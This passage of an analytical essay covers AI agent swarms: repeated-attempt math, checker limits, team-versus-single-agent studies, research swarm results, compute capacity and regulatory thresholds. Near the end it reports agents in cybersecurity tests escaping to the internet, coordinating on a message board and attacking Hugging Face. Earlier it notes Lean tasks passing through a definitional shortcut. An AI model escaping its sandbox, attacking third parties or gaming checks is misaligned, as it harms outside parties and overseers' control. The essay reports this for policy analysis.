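- **Mutual checking:** agents look for mistakes in each other's work.
- **Longer work:** fresh agents continue from the notes of earlier ones, so a project can go on for weeks.

### Repeated attempts

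If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has about an 87% chance ($1 - 0.98^{100}$) of solving it at least once in 100 attempts.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | almost 100% |
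| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with open models that are now far behind the frontier. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was given up to 250 attempts to fix each bug in a set of real software bugs, and a bug counted as fixed if any attempt passed the software's tests. The share of bugs fixed rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43% in a single attempt.

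This is a large gain, but much smaller than the formula suggests. If the model had a 15.9% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, five attempts would have fixed 58% of them. In the experiment, five attempts fixed about 30%. The formula overestimates the gain because bugs differ in difficulty, and a model that has failed to fix a bug four times will probably fail again.

When the average success rate is 2%, the benefit of repeated attempts therefore depends on how that success is spread across tasks. If every task has a 2% chance, 100 attempts at each solve 87% of them. If half the tasks have a 4% chance and the rest have none, 100 attempts solve 49%. If the model always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest, 100 attempts still solve only 2%.

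Brown and colleagues found that Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of programming-contest problems in one attempt and 7.1% when allowed 10,000 attempts at each. The Pythia models, which had seen less code in training, solved none even with 10,000 attempts. A swarm can make a weak ability useful, but if each attempt has almost no chance of success, the developer needs a better model or an easier way to split up the problem.

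### Recognising the right answer

All these results depend on having a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Software tests can often do this, and so can Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, but many other tasks have no such check.

Brown and colleagues measured the difference between producing a right answer and identifying it, using maths word problems. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama-3-8B produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of them, and with 10,000 attempts for 98.4%. The researchers then tried to choose an answer without knowing the solution, either by taking the most common one or by using another model to score them. Their best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

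Voting stops helping because more votes only identify more reliably the answer the model gives most often. If it gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, a larger vote is more likely to pick the wrong one.

An imperfect checker is also a bigger problem when right answers are rare. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it will accept about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so an accepted answer has a 9% chance of being right.

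Several checkers help only if they make different mistakes. If the errors of $N$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, a standard approximation for the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites a study in which a panel of nine AI judges was worth about two independent votes. If the errors of every pair of judges were equally correlated, that implies a correlation of about 0.44, and a thousand such judges would be worth only about 2.3 votes.

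*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a way to find this limit before paying for a large swarm. A company runs a small pilot and estimates two numbers, including $\beta$, which describes how independent evidence grows with team size. More agents keep adding evidence if $\beta$ is positive, but the total has a hard ceiling if $\beta$ is close to zero. Using different models is one possible remedy, and the same pilot can test whether it works.

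The proof checker Lean guarantees that a proof matches its formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what it should. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an earlier research swarm in which 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed because of a shortcut in a definition rather than a real proof.

### Dividing a task among agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison between teams of agents and single agents. It covers 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning to make up for working alone, so a team couldn't win just by having a larger budget.

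The researchers tried four kinds of team. In one, agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. In another, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the other two, agents discussed the task among themselves, one team with a leader and the other without. The table gives the change in each team's score relative to the single agent's.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
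| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. The large differences have a clear explanation, but the small ones mean little, especially for software engineering and command-line tasks, where each combination was tested on only 20 problems.

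A financial analysis splits naturally into parts. One agent can read the news, another the company's filings, and a third can look at its operations. The steps in the planning tasks, by contrast, depend on each other. To craft a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could see both instantly. The extra messages between agents used up the budget for reasoning.

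Coordination generally takes extra tokens, and Kim and colleagues estimate that teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many as a single agent for the same performance. They also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, though the office tasks are an exception. If this holds for newer models, teams will become unnecessary on more of today's tasks as models improve, and will be useful mainly on harder ones.

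The study provides little evidence about very large swarms, because its teams had at most four agents. It also didn't test the benefit of repeated attempts, since nothing selected the best of the separate agents' answers.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product well suited to a team of agents. A lead agent plans how to research a user's question, then creates other agents to search for information in parallel. In the company's own tests, a team with Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone, according to ZenML, a software company that collects case studies. But the system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using more tokens, an effect Kim and colleagues tried to rule out.

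Developers can also train a model to lead a team. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this with Kimi K2.5 in early 2026, using reinforcement learning to teach it when to split a task. The model can direct up to 100 agents, and Moonshot reported that this made some tasks up to 4.5 times as fast. Amdahl's law limits the gain here too. If a share $s$ of the work has to happen in order, $n$ agents can make it at most

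$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

times as fast. A speed-up of 4.5 with 100 agents would mean that about a fifth of the work had to happen in order. In that case, even a million agents couldn't make it more than 4.7 times as fast.

### What research swarms have produced

The Navier–Stokes proof is the most impressive result from a swarm so far. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents the proof with a Lean version. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 13 million per agent. Formalising and checking the proof took another 17 hours.

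OpenAI tried several other problems alongside Navier–Stokes and used about 300 billion tokens in total. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the tokens would have cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price, which puts the Navier–Stokes part at about $6.5 million. OpenAI's own costs were probably much lower.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) notes that the result was controversial. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent about a year on closely related problems using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. They published proofs for two related systems of equations the day before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI had started its swarm after hearing rumours of their progress, but says it didn't see their work. Two people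 working with AI had come close to the same result, so a swarm of ten thousand may have been a fast way to reach it but not the only way.

A much smaller swarm had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in August. The hypothesis is that certain points of a function all lie on one line. A version of Claude generated more than 600 ideas, coordinated about 60 other agents and raised the proven share of points on the line from about 42% to over 66%. It wrote 31 million tokens, while the Navier–Stokes swarm wrote about 4,000 times as many.

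Gusev and Bernal Neira tested what a swarm could do on ordinary research. They gave coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic a topic or a whole field, provided access to papers and software, and told them to keep making progress. The researchers contributed no scientific ideas. Every result had to pass a review by an agent that hadn't seen the work before, and agents based on one company's model checked work from the other's.

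Thousands of agents ran on one computer over a few weeks. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, although the usage would have cost more than $15,000 at the normal price per token. The agents produced material for 45 possible papers in optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts. They also proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they expect a full review to take months. This was their own assessment, with no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many of the papers are correct or new. An earlier project had less favourable results. AI systems screened 700 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and flagged 212 possible solutions. Of the 200 that reviewers graded, 63 were correct and only 13 were meaningful, most of them rediscoveries.

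Swarms have so far done best in mathematics and software, where computers can check much of the work. In other fields, the time people need to review results may limit a swarm's useful output long before the supply of chips does.

### The exchange rate between training and running

A company can spend extra compute on training a better model or on running more copies of its current one. The better choice depends on the length of the task.

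In the earlier calculation for tasks with many steps, ten times more training compute raised a model's success rate per step from 90% to about 95%. The last column shows roughly how many attempts the current model would need to match one attempt by the better model, if a checker can recognise a completed task.

| Length of task | Current model | Better model | Attempts needed to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
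| 1 step | 90% | 95% | 1.3 |
| 20 steps | 12% | 37% | 3.6 |
| 100 steps | 0.003% | 0.7% | about 270 |

If parameters and data grow in proportion, each token from the better model costs 3.2 times as much to produce. For the same running cost, the company could make 3.2 attempts with the current model. That is more than enough for a single step, almost enough for 20 steps and far too few for 100.

Breaking a task into steps that a computer can check can make a model much more likely to finish it. If the current model can try each step up to three times, and a reliable checker catches every mistake, its success rate per step rises from 90% to 99.9%. It would then finish 90% of the 100-step tasks, with an average of only 1.11 attempts per step. Without such a checker, even 10,000 times more training compute would raise success on these tasks to only 62%. The gain from checking would be smaller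 in practice, because a model often repeats its mistakes and checkers miss some of them.

In older experiments, too, the better choice depended on the task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, giving each the same compute to run. The smaller model found correct answers to more problems on all three maths benchmarks, but the larger one was almost always better at programming contests. On the software bugs, five attempts with a cheap model beat one attempt with either of two expensive ones.

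| Model | Attempts | Bugs fixed | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

The gap in the hardware needed to run each copy is even larger for recent models. Epoch AI estimates that the same chips can run 32 to 63 copies of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro for each copy of Claude Fable 5. On a task where Fable succeeds half the time, DeepSeek could match it on the same hardware by succeeding in only 1% to 2% of attempts. This assumes independent attempts of equal length and a perfect checker, without which most of the advantage of running more copies disappears.

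Training is also a one-off cost, so a company that expects to use a model for trillions of tokens can justify a large training run even if each task improves only a little. Someone with one valuable problem may do better to rent a swarm for a few days.

### How many agents the chips could run

Both uses compete for the same hardware. A site built for a training run can run agents as soon as the training ends.

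The Navier–Stokes swarm used very little compute by the standards of training. If its model used 3.3 trillion parameters for every token, writing 130 billion tokens took

$$2 \times 3.3 \times 10^{12} \times 1.3 \times 10^{11} \approx 8.6 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

This is one ten-thousandth of a 100-day run on a million GB200s. Reading each other's messages adds to the agents' total, and producing text uses chips less efficiently than training does. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, a million GPUs could still do the work of about 2,500 such swarms in 100 days. They could run roughly 900,000 agents at once, each writing about 41 tokens a second, the average for the Navier–Stokes agents.

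Li and Bye (2026) made a similar estimate for the whole world in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory between 2025 and 2027, the component that limits AI chip production, to work out how many GPUs manufacturers could build. They then multiplied that by the number of agents each GPU could run at once.

Li's full report estimates that the chips could support about 30 to 170 million agents based on frontier models, according to the October 2026 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. By comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents.

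These numbers are upper limits, since they would require every chip to run agents. If only a fifth of the chips did, there would be 6 to 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips idle. And hours are a poor measure of useful work if agents duplicate each other's work or need people to check everything they produce.

The capacity to run agents is growing faster than raw computing power. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares this growth with a 2.6-fold increase in 8-bit computing capacity. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a human. The number of copies is plausible given the estimate for a million GPUs, but their quality is much more uncertain.

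### Whether a swarm could produce a jump

Swarms are another possible source of overhang because they can grow much faster than training compute. Training compute takes about six years to grow 10,000-fold at its usual pace, while a company with enough chips can go from one agent to ten thousand in a day.

Where researchers have measured the benefit of more attempts, however, it grew smoothly. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved, $c$, often follows the formula

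$$c \approx e^{a k^{b}},$$

where $k$ is the number of attempts. Their results for software bugs with one and 250 attempts give $a = -1.84$ and $b = -0.21$. The formula then predicts 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 30%. It gives 39% for 25 attempts, 56% for 250 and 70% for 2,500. A company could use a small swarm to forecast roughly what one ten times as large would do, at least on tasks with a good checker.

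The consequences can still be sudden, because some tasks need only one success: a mathematician needs one valid proof, and an attacker may need only one working exploit. If a model finds an exploit once in a thousand attempts, a benchmark that allows one attempt per task will almost certainly miss it, and so will a tester who makes ten attempts. An attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of finding it.

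Spending more can also bring results earlier. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman and Emberson (2026) found that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. Someone who spends 13 times as much as others can therefore get results about a year before them, if today's models can reach the required level at all. A five-month lead would take about three times the usual spending. Such leads wouldn't last long if prices kept falling at this rate, since a swarm like the one that solved the Navier–Stokes problem would cost about $500,000 after one year and less than $40,000 after two.

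Agents may also form a swarm that nobody planned. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had reached the internet and turned an online service into a message board. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite investigators who counted about 1,200 agents on the board over six days. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of single agents could not have revealed how the agents would coordinate, though the incident doesn't show that the group was more capable than its members.

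### General capability from a network of agents

Some researchers expect networks of this kind to matter more than any single model. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could take the form of many specialised services. Some would develop new services, so the whole system could learn to do almost any task without a central all-purpose agent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, suggests that general intelligence could first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not individually general.

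On this view, better ways for agents to find, pay and check each other might be enough for a large gain in capability, without a million-GPU run. Economies already work this way, producing things like modern aircraft that no person could build alone.

The comparison is weaker for copies of the same model, because they have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Specialists help only if their skills differ. Suppose one model solves 70% of maths tasks and 40% of coding tasks, while another does the reverse. A network that sent maths tasks to the first and coding tasks to the second would solve 70% of both. That is a useful improvement, but the network could still solve only tasks that one of the models could already solve. To gain new abilities, the agents would have to combine their skills on a single task, which depends on good planning and communication.

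Current models often coordinate and delegate poorly. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) describes how models in very large groups become convinced that something is impossible when it isn't. They also delegate badly, for example by giving overly specific instructions based on guesses. The post attributes these problems to RL that hasn't prepared models for this kind of work. Training like Moonshot's may therefore help, but it improves the model itself, so a swarm that relies on it isn't a pure alternative to training.

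The best results also came from strong models. OpenAI started its swarm partly because of what it called a "step change" in its internal model, and Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude for its August result. Gusev and Bernal Neira had spent months building elaborate tools for research agents without much success, but they got results within a day of replacing the tools with newer models and simple instructions. Kim and colleagues found that more capable models did better in every kind of team.

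A better base model and a larger swarm can strengthen each other. If a larger training run raised success on a hard task from 0.001% to 0.1%, a single user would hardly notice, but a swarm making 1,000 attempts would go from a 1% chance of at least one success to 63%. An ordinary step in training would then greatly change what the swarm could do.

### Why compute thresholds miss swarms

Laws that use training compute to identify powerful models don't count any of this. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. California's frontier AI law applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including compute for later fine-tuning and RL. Epoch AI projects that around 30 notable models will exceed the California threshold by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

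If a swarm is based on one of those models, the model's developer still has legal obligations. The legal gap is larger for models below the thresholds. Training the 100-billion-parameter model in the first worked example takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, which is below both thresholds. Running ten thousand copies of it doesn't automatically change its legal status, although the EU can also designate a model as a systemic risk for reasons other than training compute.

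Counting the compute for running the agents wouldn't solve the problem. If copies of this small model wrote 130 billion tokens, as the Navier–Stokes swarm did, they would use only $2.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, adding 0.4% to the training compute. A limit low enough to cover such a swarm would also cover a great deal of ordinary use.

Regulators could instead require developers to test their models in groups, with as many attempts as a well-funded attacker could afford. Developers would need to update those tests regularly, even for models that haven't changed, because the same budget buys a larger swarm every year.
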